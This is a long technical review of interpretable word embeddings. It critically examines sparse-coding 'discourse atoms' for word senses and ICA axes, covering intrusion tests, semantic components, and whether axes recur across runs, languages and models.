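A second test used people's similarity ratings for about 2,000 pairs of words, each shown in a context. Arora and colleagues computed a vector for each word in its context, as above, and compared the similarity of these vectors with the ratings. The rank correlation was 0.652, just below the 0.657 of Huang and colleagues, who had trained new sense vectors on the text. Ordinary skip-gram vectors, which ignore the context, reached 0.622. The improvement of 0.03 may come from using the context at all rather than from the atoms. Averaging each word's vector with the vectors of the words around it would have been a useful control.

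### The police lineup

Arora and colleagues also designed a test called a police lineup, inspired by the word intrusion test. It mixes the true senses of a word with senses of other words, and a person or computer has to pick out the true ones. The test uses 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses from WordNet. College students described each sense with eight related words. For example, they described one sense of "bat" with "navigate, nocturnal, mouse, wing, cave, sonic, fly, dark".

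When the method picked four of 20 candidates, it had a precision of 65% and a recall of 75%. On average, about 2.6 of its four picks were correct, and there were 3.5 true senses to find. Random picks would have a precision of 18% and a recall of 20%. Arora and colleagues gave the same test to graduate students in science and engineering at American universities. The method did about as well as the non-native speakers among them, who had used or studied English for seven to ten years.

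This is the most impressive of the three results, but it does not test the atoms alone. Arora and colleagues found the atoms too coarse for this task, because WordNet has far more senses than there are atoms. They therefore scored each candidate by adding its similarity to an atom and its similarity to the word's own vector, after correcting both for candidates that are similar to everything. The procedure also includes the atoms of related forms of the word, such as "bats", and each atom supplies two candidates, so the five atoms of a single form could supply 10 of the 20. Much of the selection may therefore depend on the word's own vector, and a score without the atoms would show how much they add.

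The wrong candidates also come from random other words, so most have little to do with the word being tested. Distinguishing the animal sense of "bat" from a legal term is much easier than distinguishing two closely related senses of one word. The test shows that word vectors contain information about several senses, but it provides less evidence about whether sparse coding separates them correctly.

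### Writing definitions from atoms

Zhu and colleagues later trained a neural network to write a dictionary definition from a word's vector and one of its discourse atoms. Nobody had labelled which atom belonged to which definition, so the network had to learn the matching too. Its output for "crane" included "a tall wading bird with a long bill".

Three people rated the definitions of 180 words with many senses, with partial credit for partly correct definitions. Precision was 0.204 and recall was 0.116, up from 0.155 and 0.036 for an earlier model that used only the word vector. Much of the rise in recall probably comes from writing roughly three definitions per word instead of one. The gain in precision seems to come from adding part-of-speech information and a penalty for repetitive text. Without these two additions, precision was again 0.155, though recall was still 0.091. Even with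 them, 71% of the definitions were completely wrong.

Atoms with larger coefficients tended to produce better definitions. Definitions from atoms with the top 10% of coefficients scored 0.35 on average, compared with 0.19 for all atoms. Zhu and colleagues think that large coefficients belong to more common senses, which are easier to define. We would also expect this difference if many of the smallest coefficients are noise.

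In *xSense*, Chang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder like SPINE instead of k-SVD. Their model takes a word and a sentence, and uses the sentence to choose among the five largest coefficients in the word's code. Judges compared four models on 200 examples and ranked its definition first 34% of the time, compared with 31% for the next-best model. For words that appeared in several senses, the figures were 43% and 28%, but these come from only 26 and 17 first-place rankings.

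The mistakes show a problem with using such a code as an explanation. In a sentence about tying knots, the model defined "tie" correctly, but the dimension it had chosen was about sport, with "unbeaten", "tiebreaker" and "victor" as its closest words. For "bass" in a sentence about fishing, the model chose a dimension about boats, which at least fits the scene, but its definition described a bass guitar. The network that writes the definition also receives the word vector and the sentence directly, so either the definition or the chosen dimension can be wrong while the other is right.

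### Building dictionaries in other languages

Khodak and colleagues used the atoms to build versions of WordNet in French and Russian. Their method translates a word into English and takes all the WordNet senses of the translations as candidates. It then represents each candidate by a vector made from its synonyms, definition and example sentences, and keeps the candidates whose vectors are similar enough to the word's vector.

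The coarseness of the atoms helps with words that have several closely related senses. If a candidate falls just short of the threshold but belongs to the same atom as an accepted sense, and the two have similar related words, the method accepts it too.

For the evaluation, native speakers judged about 12,000 pairs of words and candidate senses in each language. The score was a version of the F-score that gives more weight to precision:

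| Method | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Average vector of the synonyms | 60.6 | 54.5 |
| Vectors with definitions and examples | 66.2 | 64.5 |
| The same, with discourse atoms | 68.4 | 65.2 |

Most of the improvement came from better vectors for the candidates. The atoms added 2.2 points in French and 0.7 in Russian. That was enough for the French version to score clearly higher than WOLF, an existing French WordNet that draws on WordNets in several European languages and scored 65.2.

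### Sparse codes for words in context

There is less need to split a mixture with contextual vectors, such as those from BERT, but sparse coding can still help with word sense disambiguation (WSD), which means choosing the right sense for each occurrence of a word from a given list. Unlike sense induction, WSD uses training texts with labelled senses. Gábor Berend introduced a sparse coding method for English WSD in 2020, and *Combating the Curse of Multilinguality in Cross-Lingual WSD by Aligning Sparse Contextualized* (Berend, 2023) extended it to 17 other languages.

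The method learns a dictionary of 3,000 atoms from contextual vectors, with an ℓ1 penalty and non-negative coefficients. From the labelled texts, it then calculates how much more often than chance each atom is active when a word has a given sense. The logarithms of these ratios become the weights between atoms and senses. To label a new occurrence, the method multiplies each active atom's coefficient by that atom's weight for each sense, adds up the results for each sense and picks the sense with the highest total.

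Berend compared this with a standard method that averages the dense vectors of each sense and picks the nearest average. In English, F-scores across the last four layers of BERT were 73.6 to 74.9 for the dense vectors and 76.2 to 77.9 for the sparse codes. The gain was larger with XLM-R, a model trained on many languages, at 5 to 7 points.

For the other languages, Berend used pairs of translated words to find a linear map, such as a rotation, from each language's vectors to the English ones. He then coded the mapped vectors with the English dictionary. The average F-score was 68.47 with sparse codes and 66.96 with dense vectors, and the sparse codes did better in all of the 17 languages except Danish. A dictionary learned from English text can therefore describe word senses in languages as different as Basque and Japanese, although the labelled senses and the translated pairs came from people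 and existing dictionaries.

The comparison changes two things at once, because the sparse method also represents each sense by weights on atoms instead of an average vector. As with the static codes of Faruqui and colleagues, part of the gain may come from the added dimensions, whether or not each atom has a clear meaning.

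## What do the axes found by ICA mean?

Unlike an atom in a sparse code, an ICA axis gives nearly every word a nonzero value. Since words violate the independence assumption behind Comon's theorem, we can find out whether the axes mean anything only by inspecting and testing them.

### Grammar from word counts

In *WordICA*, Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen (2010) applied ICA to words three years before word2vec appeared. They counted how often each word occurs right next to each of roughly one to two thousand common words, then added one to each count and took the logarithm so that frequent words would not dominate.

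A small experiment used 100 words from a researchers' mailing list and extracted ten components. The third was strong for singular nouns such as "model" and "problem". The plurals "models" and "problems" were strong in both the third and the fifth, while "psychology" and "neuroscience" were strong in the third and the fourth. The tenth was strong for "can", "may", "must" and similar verbs. With only ten components, some covered more than one group of words. The ninth, for instance, was strong for "their" and "our" but also for "learning".

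In a larger experiment, Honkela and colleagues used 10,000 words from Project Gutenberg books to compare ICA with SVD, a matrix factorisation closely related to PCA and used in latent semantic analysis. They scored the features from each method against 58 grammatical categories from the Brown corpus, whose texts have hand-labelled parts of speech. For each pair of categories, such as adjectives and verbs, the score is high if one feature is large only for the adjectives and another only for the verbs. ICA scored clearly higher than SVD.

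Part of this lead may come from how the score is calculated. Words in neither category lower the score by their distance from zero on the two features, and most words are close to zero on sparse features, whatever those features represent. For two independent features with variance one, this distance averages 1.25 if the features are Gaussian, but 0.44 for the two sparse sources in the earlier example. Sparse features would therefore score better even if they had nothing to do with grammar. The plots, which show adjectives and verbs lying along separate axes with ICA but not with SVD, are more convincing.

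Honkela and colleagues point out that the two methods perform about equally when all features are used together, because both sets of features contain the same information. ICA helps only if someone wants to interpret the features one at a time.

### What 512 components are about

In *Independent Components of Word Embeddings Represent Semantic Features*, Musil and Mareček (2022) applied ICA to embeddings rather than counts. They trained 512-dimensional word2vec vectors on the One Billion Word Benchmark, which is mostly news. For each component, an annotator then looked at the top 50 words at each end and the words for which that component was the strongest.

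The annotator found a meaning at one end of 378 components, at both ends of 15 and at neither end of 119, so 77% of the components were readable in at least one direction. Their topics reflect the news, with 35 components about sports, 28 about numbers, 26 about countries and 13 about individual US states.

Most components are one-sided. Nearly all words lie close to zero, and a small group lies far out in one direction. Such a component is more like a label that a few words have than a scale from hot to cold. Some components are two-sided, such as one from vectors trained on Wikipedia that has "headmistress" and "abbess" at one end and men's first names at the other.

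The labels can be oddly specific. One component contains the surnames of famous people called David, including Copperfield, Beckham and Letterman. Years, percentages and basketball scores each have their own component. The annotator missed one for words from a single author's blog posts. The connection between those words became clear only after a search of the training text, so a component that seems unreadable may still reflect a real pattern in the corpus.

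Because people can see themes in almost any list, Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, followed up with a word intrusion test. They tested both ends of all 512 dimensions, 1,024 directions in total, with three people and with language models. The table shows how often the judges found the intruder:

| Judge | word2vec coordinates | PCA | ICA |
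|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, average | 31% | not tested | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | not tested | 51% |

The ICA scores look low because most components have one meaningless end, where a judge can only guess. Suppose people always find the intruder in a readable direction and guess correctly 20% of the time in the others. A score of 42% means that 27% of the directions are readable, or 54% of the components if each has one readable end. The same calculation gives 27% for the word2vec coordinates. For GPT-4 on the ICA components it gives 78%, almost the same as the annotator's 77%.

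The 78% is only a rough figure. GPT-3.5 tended to pick words in certain positions, so Musil and Mareček asked each question five times, rotating the words' positions, and required at least three correct answers. A model that guessed at random each time would pass 6% of the questions, compared with 20% if each were asked once.

All three people chose the correct intruder for 190 ICA directions and the same wrong word for 82. For the word2vec coordinates, all three chose the correct intruder 90 times and the same wrong word 120 times.

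ICA did much worse on vectors from BERT, which splits many words into shorter pieces. Musil and Mareček averaged BERT's vectors over all occurrences of each piece, and found components for pieces that start or end with a particular letter. When they combined the vectors of a word's pieces into one vector per word, most components grouped words that shared a piece, often one with no meaning of its own. The least Gaussian directions can reflect how a model splits words rather than what the words mean.

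### Searching with two components

If components act like labels, one should be able to search for words that have two of them. Musil and Mareček did this by multiplying. They first flipped components where necessary so that the readable end was positive, then looked for the words with the largest product of two components. In vectors trained on fiction, this gave

- sound × animals: growl, barking, purr, growls, whine
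- sound × door: click, clang, creak, thud, clanged
- clothing × army: fatigues, uniforms, regimental, insignia, Infantry

These examples were picked by hand. A table of countries and sports in the 2022 paper is fairer because it includes combinations that hardly exist. Sweden and football gives "Ibrahimovic", and France and tennis gives "Monfils". But China and Formula 1 gives "melamine", and Germany and basketball gives "Winnenden", a German town.

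Multiplication makes such errors likely when few words have both labels. A word with values of 8 and 0.5 has a product of 4, so it ranks above a word with 1.9 on both, whose product is 3.6. Ranking words by the smaller of their two values would favour those with both labels.

### How few axes describe a word?

The earlier example of "ferrari" as [cars] + [italian] comes from *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, which used 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors trained on text8, an English corpus of only 17 million words. Each name in brackets is the top word of an axis. "Sushi" is likewise [japanese] + [dishes], and "fellini" is [italian] + [film]. No word has large values on both [dishes] and [cars].

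These examples come from a figure of words that the researchers chose because each has two large components, so they don't show how common such words are. Two further experiments covered all the axes.

The first was an automatic version of the intrusion test. For each axis, it takes the top five words and a random intruder and computes

(average distance from the intruder to the top words) / (average distance between the top words)

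DistRatio, the average of this ratio over all axes, is about 1 if the top words have no more in common with each other than with the intruder. It was 1.04 for ZCA (a form of whitening that keeps the vectors as close as possible to their original coordinates), 1.13 for PCA, 1.26 for varimax (a rotation method from statistics) and 1.57 for ICA.

All four methods whiten the same vectors and differ only by a rotation, which leaves every distance unchanged, so the gap must come from which words end up at the top of each axis. However, the test doesn't involve people, and words count as related whenever they are close together in the embedding.

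The second experiment kept only the k largest components of each word, ignoring the sign, and set the rest to zero. It measured accuracy on analogies, counting an answer as correct if the right word was among the ten nearest, and the correlation with people's similarity ratings:

| Components kept | Analogies: PCA | Varimax | ICA | Similarity: PCA | Varimax | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
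| 10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 300 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With ten components, ICA retains about 70% of the analogy score and 80% of the similarity score it gets with all 300, far more than the other methods. But the ten components describe nationality well and grammar poorly. For analogies about the capitals of well-known countries, accuracy is 0.90 with ten components and 0.97 with all 300. It is 0.02 and 0.13 for turning adjectives into adverbs, and 0.17 and 0.40 for the past tense.

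Whitening also has a cost. With all 300 components, the vectors before whitening scored 0.62 on analogies and 0.48 on similarity.

### Why does ICA beat varimax?

Varimax also looks for a rotation that gives each word a few large components, and on whitened vectors it is almost a form of ICA. Write y₁ to y₃₀₀ for a word's components after rotation. The appendix of *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* shows that for whitened data, varimax essentially minimises the sum, over all words and all pairs of different axes j and k, of

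yⱼ² yₖ²

A rotation does not change the length of a word's vector, so the square of its squared length is also fixed:

(y₁² + … + y₃₀₀²)² = (sum of all yⱼ⁴) + (sum of yⱼ² yₖ² over all pairs with j ≠ k)

Minimising the second sum therefore maximises the first. Since every axis has variance one, this is the same as maximising the total kurtosis. Three related rotation methods, which differ from varimax by a term that is nearly constant for whitened data, also scored 1.26 on DistRatio.

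FastICA, as used here, measures non-Gaussianity with log cosh, while kurtosis uses the fourth power and is more sensitive to outliers. This sensitivity may explain the gap. In English fastText vectors from the same paper, the ICA axes have a mean kurtosis of 130 but a median of 30, so a few axes have extremely heavy tails.

ICA's DistRatio rose from 1.42 after 100 iterations to 1.55 after 10,000, so the results might also reflect how thoroughly each method searched for its best rotation. Running FastICA with kurtosis as its contrast function would help to separate the two explanations.

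### Similarity, one axis at a time

Readable axes make it possible to say why two words are similar. In Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, the same researchers rescaled each word's ICA vector to length one. The cosine similarity of two words is then the sum of the products of their components:

cos(v, w) = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v₃₀₀w₃₀₀

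Each product shows how much one axis contributes. For "ultraviolet" and "light" in 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, the largest contributions are

| Axis | "ultraviolet" | "light" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| [spectrum] | 0.535 | 0.554 | 0.296 |
| [chemistry] | 0.265 | 0.114 | 0.030 |
| [function words] | not in its top five | 0.379 | 0.022 |
| [boxing] | not in its top five | 0.230 | 0.014 |
| All 300 axes | | | 0.485 |

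The [spectrum] axis accounts for 61% of the similarity between "ultraviolet" and "light". The [boxing] component of "light" probably comes from weight classes such as light heavyweight, and it contributes little because "ultraviolet" has almost no [boxing] component. The [space] axis contributes 0.155 of the total similarity of 0.260 between "ultraviolet" and "spacecraft".

The formula works for any rotation, so PCA gives the same total of 0.485. But PCA's largest single product is only 0.024, on an axis without a clear meaning. ICA's advantage is that it concentrates the similarity in a few products, on axes that people can name. The method also works for vectors of words in context. When the two words occur in the same sentence, a [light] axis contributes 0.186 of a total of 0.576 in the language model GPT-2, and 0.388 of 0.699 in the language model Pythia.

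Yamagiwa and colleagues also removed the [female] component from the vector of "woman", which made the vector more similar to those of "man" and "boy". This is stronger evidence of the component's meaning than a list of top words, because it shows that changing the component has the effect its name suggests.

A proposed significance test for deciding which components are large enough to count treats each component as a Gaussian variable with a standard deviation of 1/√300, or 0.058. Under this test, "ultraviolet" has three significant axes: [spectrum], [chemistry] and [space]. The p-values can be tiny, such as 10⁻²⁰ for [spectrum], but they shouldn't be taken literally. ICA selects axes along which the words don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so large values are more common than the test assumes. The test can also give inconsistent results. For example, [chemistry] is significant for "ultraviolet"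 and "light" as a pair but not for "light" alone.

All these cosines refer to centred and whitened vectors. They can differ from the cosines of the original embeddings, which the sum doesn't explain.

### The components are not independent

The main objection to this use of ICA is that the components it finds aren't independent. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki noted in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis* (2001) that this is common in practice, and proposed using the remaining dependence to place related components close together.

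Oyama and colleagues did something similar for word vectors. They used the same measure as before, E(Sᵢ²Sⱼ²), the average product of squares, which was 1.93 for [dishes] and [beer] instead of 1. Varimax minimises these products, but no rotation removes them completely.

The words that contribute most to a high value tend to have both components' meanings. For a component about DNA and one about acids, the value is 2.32, and the largest contribution comes from "ribose", a sugar found in RNA. Its coordinates on the two axes multiply to about 61, the same product as for a word nearly eight standard deviations from the mean on both. For [greek] and [goddess], the top contributors are "demeter", "hephaestus" and "hestia".

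To test whether dependent components are related in meaning, Oyama and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the top words of each of 100 components, along with those of its most dependent partner and of a random component with which it had little dependence. The model judged the dependent partner to be more closely related in 69% of comparisons and the random component in 27%. For the fifth most dependent partner, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%. Dependence is therefore loosely related to similarity in meaning. Some axes may have no meaning to compare. For example, one axis mostly follows word frequency, and its top words include "and", "was" and "in".

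Oyama and colleagues also linked the 150 most coherent components into a tree, using the pairs with the strongest dependence. Neighbours in the tree include [windows] and [cpu], as well as [spacecraft], [aircraft] and [ship]. The dependence between components thus shows how topics relate, which a list of separate axes leaves out.

For the ICA model, however, it is a real failure. Why are so many of the axes readable anyway?

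In the earlier example, each of the two sparse sources was nonzero for 5% of words, so under independence, 5% of the words with the first source also have the second. If this share rises to 9.7% and the signs stay random, E(s₁²s₂²) becomes 1.93, the same value as for [dishes] and [beer]. The excess kurtosis is still 17 along a true axis, while at 45 degrees it rises only from 8.5 to 9.9. The true axes remain the least Gaussian directions by a wide margin, and this would change only if more than a third of the words with one source also had the other. This suggests that ICA can tolerate a fair amount of dependence between sparse sources.

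Random signs are a simplification, since most real components are one-sided. If each source is a label that words either have or lack, a similar overlap also gives the two labels a correlation of about 0.05. ICA can't return correlated components, so it would have to adjust them, for instance by subtracting about 0.03 times [beer] from [dishes], which is too little to change the top words much.

The distortion is larger when one label contains another. Suppose 5% of words are about cars and a fifth of these are about racing. The two labels have a correlation of 0.44, so ICA can't return both. But racing and "cars other than racing cars" have a correlation of only −0.02, so ICA could return axes very close to these two. Both axes would be easy to interpret, and each would probably pass an intrusion test, but a person who named the second one "cars" would be wrong about every word about racing.

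## Are the ICA axes the same across runs, languages and models?

An ICA axis that is easy to interpret may still be an accident, because FastICA starts from random directions and the word vectors depend on the texts they were trained on. If the axes reflect how people use words, similar axes should appear in other runs, languages and models.

There is good evidence that two languages share some of their ICA axes, but much weaker evidence that they share most of them. Nobody seems to have tested whether the axes can be paired across languages without knowing any translations.

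### Seven languages

The best-known experiment, in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, compares English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. The researchers took 300-dimensional fastText vectors that another group had trained separately for each language, and kept 50,000 words per language. They ran ICA on each language separately and flipped axes where necessary so that each axis's longer tail was positive.

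They needed a dictionary only to compare the results. For Spanish, it had 11,965 word pairs, such as "sea" and "mar", covering 4,991 different English words. Across these pairs, they correlated each of the 300 English axes with each of the 300 Spanish axes. They matched the English and Spanish axes with the highest correlation, then repeated this with the remaining axes until every axis had a partner.

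The five axes that matched best across the languages were about first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants and meals. For each English axis, the researchers took the five top words and looked up their translations. In the other six languages, the translations also had large values on the matching axis and small values on most others. The researchers chose the words by their English values alone, so the choice didn't guarantee large values in the other languages. But the comparison covers only the 100 best-matched axes out of 300.

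The matching procedure gives every axis a partner even if the two have nothing in common, so the researchers used PCA as a control, with the same vectors, dictionary and matching procedure. The matched PCA axes had weaker correlations than the matched ICA axes, and many pairs of PCA axes that should have been unrelated had correlations well away from zero.

PCA is easy to beat here because its directions can be very unstable. If two principal directions have variances of 1.00 and 0.99, a covariance of 0.01 between them rotates both by 32 degrees. PCA axes can therefore fail to match even when two spaces have almost the same shape. Varimax would have been a stronger control because, on whitened vectors, it is almost a form of ICA.

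### BERT and image models

The researchers repeated the procedure with BERT, using its vectors for 100,000 tokens from news sentences. They matched the BERT axes to the English fastText axes by pairing each token with the same word in fastText. ICA again gave a much clearer match than PCA, with shared axes for first names, numbers, and ships and the sea.

The axis for ships and the sea also separated two uses of "shore". Two occurrences that meant the land beside the sea had large values, while one from "shore up" had a value near zero. This is a single example, but it is what we would hope for from a contextual embedding.

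Yamagiwa and colleagues later compared GloVe with the language models BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia-160m. They found more than 100 ICA axes with a common meaning in all five, and saw no such axes with PCA. This is a stronger result than a match between two models, although all five were trained on English text and the evidence is again mostly visual.

The 2023 experiments also included five image models. The researchers took 100 images from each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and ran ICA on each model's vectors. They could compare two image models without a dictionary, because both had vectors for the same images. To link images with words, they split the category names into single words, so a photograph of a king snake was paired with both "king" and "snake". One shared axis had large values for pictures of bottles and beer, and for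 the words "beer", "bottle" and "wine".

The strength of the correlation between matched axes is informative, but the number of matches is not. The researchers used a version of the image model ViT as the reference and kept only the axes that had a partner in all four other models. This left 276 axes for ICA and 292 for PCA, even though the PCA axes matched much less clearly.

The version of ViT tested came from CLIP, which learned to match images with text, so its agreement with word vectors is less surprising. The researchers point out that ResMLP and Swin, two of the other models, also agree well with fastText. But these two probably learned to classify images into ImageNet's own categories, in which case part of the agreement may come from shared labels.

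### Translating with matched axes

A more demanding test is to use the axes for translation. If the axes of two languages match, a word and its translation should have similar components. For each target language (Spanish, French, German, Italian or Russian), the researchers searched for the vector closest to each of 1,500 English test words among 50,000 words in that language, correcting for words that are close to many others.

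For comparison, they used the dictionary to fit linear maps from English to the other language by least squares, which allows any matrix, and by Procrustes, which allows only rotations and reflections. They also tested MUSE, a second set of fastText vectors whose publishers had already aligned the languages. Finally, they repeated everything after multiplying each language's vectors by a different random matrix, which rotates the space and stretches it unevenly.

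The table shows how often the closest word was a correct translation, averaged over the five languages:

| Method | 157-language vectors | The same, distorted | MUSE vectors | The same, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 84.7% | 55.3% | 78.9% | 51.4% |
| Procrustes | 85.0% | 18.7% | 78.4% | 20.2% |
| ICA | 19.5% | 18.6% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| PCA | 0.9% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.4% |

The first set is named for the 157 languages it covers and includes the vectors from the seven-language experiment. A random guess among 50,000 candidates would be right about 0.002% of the time, so ICA's 19.5% accuracy is strong evidence that the languages share some axes. PCA's 0.9% confirms that the matching procedure alone can't produce a score as high as ICA's.

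But ICA translates less than a quarter as many words as the maps fitted to the dictionary. More than a quarter of the axes may still match, because the correct word has to rank above words with similar meanings, and a moderate number of mismatched axes may be enough to put "boats" ahead of "ships". Still, we would expect a much higher score if nearly all axes matched closely. The score also varies by language, from 27.2% for Spanish to 11.3% for Russian.

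*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* describes ICA as an unsupervised method, which is true of how it finds the axes but not of the translations. The researchers matched the axes using the same training dictionary as for the two linear maps, with about 5,000 English words, and the paper's appendix acknowledges that this step is supervised. However, ICA uses the dictionary only to put 300 axes in the right order, whereas a Procrustes map uses it to fit 44,850 free angles.

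### Why distortion doesn't affect ICA

The random matrices lower the Procrustes score from 85.0% to 18.7% but barely change the score for ICA. Suppose that someone replaces every word vector x by Qx, where Q is an invertible matrix. Let W be a matrix that whitens the original vectors and W′ one that whitens the distorted ones, so that

z = Wx and z′ = W′Qx

Substituting x = W⁻¹z into the second equation gives

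z′ = Rz, with R = W′QW⁻¹

Both z and z′ are white, so the covariance of z′, RRᵀ, must be the identity matrix. R is therefore a rotation or reflection. The two sets of word vectors have the same shape, so ICA finds the same directions in both. Each word has the same components in both sets, except for their order and signs.

This argument does not require the components to be independent, but it does assume that FastICA finds the best rotation every time. The Spanish score fell from 27.2% to 22.7% after the distortion, which suggests that FastICA sometimes finds different axes.

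Procrustes fails because no rotation can undo uneven stretching. After distortion, it scores about the same as ICA on the 157-language vectors and well below ICA on the MUSE vectors. It is misleading to conclude from such results, as the paper does, that ICA performs comparably to the supervised methods, because ICA whitens the vectors first and Procrustes, as used here, does not. Whitening both languages before fitting the Procrustes map would have turned the distortion into a rotation, which Procrustes can undo.

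That test would also have helped to interpret the 19.5%. Matching ICA axes amounts to choosing one rotation between two whitened spaces. A Procrustes map fitted to the same spaces would show how accurate a good rotation can be, and therefore how much accuracy is lost by matching ICA axes instead.

The same argument casts doubt on the researchers' suggestion that ICA scores much better on the MUSE vectors because these are already aligned across languages. Aligning languages means multiplying their vectors by a matrix, which should make no difference to ICA. The paper's results confirm this. The random matrices differ between languages, so they destroy the alignment, yet ICA's score stays at 43.3%.

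The cause must therefore be something else, perhaps the texts or settings used to train the two sets of vectors. Greater similarity between the MUSE languages' spaces can't alone explain the difference, since the supervised maps do worse on MUSE than on the 157-language vectors. The gap between 19.5% and 43.3% shows that the degree of matching depends heavily on the embeddings, even when the languages are the same.

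### Ten runs on the same vectors

The seven-language experiment compares one set of axes from each language. If another run of FastICA on the same English vectors would give different axes, some of the English axes are unlikely to match any Spanish axis.

In *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) tested whether ICA axes are consistent across runs and languages, using fastText vectors for 50,000 words each of English, Japanese and Chinese. They ran ICA ten times on each language and used Icasso, a method other researchers had developed for brain imaging, to compare the runs.

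1. Collect the 300 components from each of the ten runs, 3,000 in total.
2. Measure the similarity of two components by the absolute value of their correlation across words, which ignores arbitrary signs.
3. Start with every component in its own cluster and keep merging the most similar clusters until 300 are left.
4. Give each cluster a quality index, which is the average similarity within the cluster minus the average similarity between its members and all other components.

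If a component appears in almost the same form in every run, its cluster has an index close to 1. Li and colleagues found a clear drop in quality below 0.8. English had 118 clusters above that value, Japanese had 64 and Chinese had 104. By this standard, 21% to 39% of each language's 300 components are reproducible, even though every run uses the same vectors.

Even these numbers could be too high. The index's formula includes the similarity of each component with itself, so a cluster with a single member has a within-cluster similarity of 1. A component that appeared only once in ten runs could therefore score close to 1. Li and colleagues don't report cluster sizes, so we can't tell whether this happened.

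It is also unclear why the languages differ. Less Gaussian axes may be easier to find again, which would explain the result for English but not for Chinese. In the seven-language experiment, the median excess kurtosis was 30 for English, 21 for Japanese and 12 for Chinese, so Chinese should have had fewer stable components than Japanese. Li and colleagues suggest that Chinese words have more meanings, because each corresponds to more English words in their dictionary, but they don't test this.

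More recent work on text embeddings, which represent a whole sentence or passage by one vector, found one prominent component to be more stable. In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) applied ICA to English sentences and their translations together, then measured how much each component differed between a sentence and its translation. In models that are good at finding translations, much of the difference was in one component, which seemed to represent mainly the language the sentence was written in.

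Myntti and colleagues ran ICA eight times on each of four models, with translations in ten languages. The language component was stable for all ten languages in two of the models, for nine in the third and for seven in the fourth. In one of the unstable cases, Ukrainian, six runs agreed with each other and the other two agreed only with one another, as if ICA had converged on two different solutions.

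This test is easier than Li and colleagues' because it concerns only the component with the largest difference, out of 32 instead of 300. In preliminary experiments, larger numbers of components gave no clear peak or did not converge, which Myntti and colleagues attribute to their small and uniform datasets. The experiment also can't show whether languages learned separately share axes, since each model had learned all the languages together.

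### How many axes do three languages share?

Li and colleagues then compared the components of English, Japanese and Chinese. They tested whether pairs of components from different languages were correlated across translations more strongly than chance would allow, and grouped those that were. Of the 47 resulting groups, 26 had components from all three languages, seven from English and Japanese, ten from Japanese and Chinese, and four from Chinese and English.

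Many of the groups have an easily recognisable theme. In one, the top words are "boat", "sail" and "buoy" in English, the words for fishing industry, fisherman and whaling in Japanese, and the words for fisherman, sampan and whaling in Chinese. Others are about religion, film, mathematics and war.

Li and colleagues conclude that about 30% of the axes are similar across languages. The 47 groups contain 120 components, which is 34% of 354, the number they compared. But 354 is three times 118, the number of stable English components. They took 118 components from each language, although only 64 were stable in Japanese and 104 in Chinese:

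| | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components from one run of ICA | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Clusters with quality above 0.8 | 118 | 64 | 104 |
| Components compared across languages | 118 | 118 | 118 |
| Components with a partner in another language | 37 | 43 | 40 |

The 34% is therefore neither the share of all axes that match nor the share of stable ones. The 120 matched components are 13% of all 900, but the true share is probably higher because Li and colleagues did not compare the remaining 546. The matched components would be 42% of the 286 stable ones if all 120 were stable, but they don't report how many were. English has the clearest figure because all 118 of its components were above the threshold. Of these, 37 (31%) had a partner in at least one other language, and 26 had partners in both.

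The standard for a match was also low. With thousands of words, even a weak correlation is statistically significant, and the weakest correlations counted as matches here were between 0.11 and 0.15. A correlation of 0.15 means one component accounts for about 2% of the variance of the other. Many of the matches may be much stronger, but a significant correlation doesn't by itself show that two axes have the same meaning.

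To check whether matched axes had the same meaning, Li and colleagues asked five people who knew all three languages whether the axes' top words belonged to the same category. The answers had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.364, which Li and colleagues interpret as fair agreement between the axes and human judgement. But kappa only measures how much the judges agreed with each other, not whether they thought the axes matched.

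The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many matches the judges accepted. Kappa uses the agreement expected by chance, which is p² + (1 − p)² if a proportion p of all answers are "yes". Li and colleagues give this as 0.531, so the judges accepted either about 62% or about 38% of the matches. Even the higher figure would leave many doubtful matches.

These results support the claim that some axes recur across languages, but not the 2023 paper's stronger claim that the meanings of the axes are "nearly universal". The mismatches may be partly due to FastICA rather than to the languages, because an axis that doesn't reappear in a second run on Japanese is unlikely to reappear in English. Matching the stable components of all seven languages would help separate the two causes.

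The study by Li and colleagues seems to be the closest to an independent replication so far, though it used the same family of vectors. They also tried ICA on BERT vectors in the three languages, but it did not converge, probably because they had too few translated sentences. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) compares separately trained English, Chinese and French BERT models and finds that their sentence vectors share some geometry, but it doesn't look for individual axes.

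### Matching axes without a dictionary

If two languages have the same axes, it might be possible to match them without any translations. Researchers have been able to match whole spaces this way for years. *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes* (2018) treats the words of each language as a cloud of points and looks for a rotation and a pairing of the points that make the clouds fit. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews such methods and notes that one works even for English and Finnish, though these methods remain less accurate than maps fitted to a dictionary.

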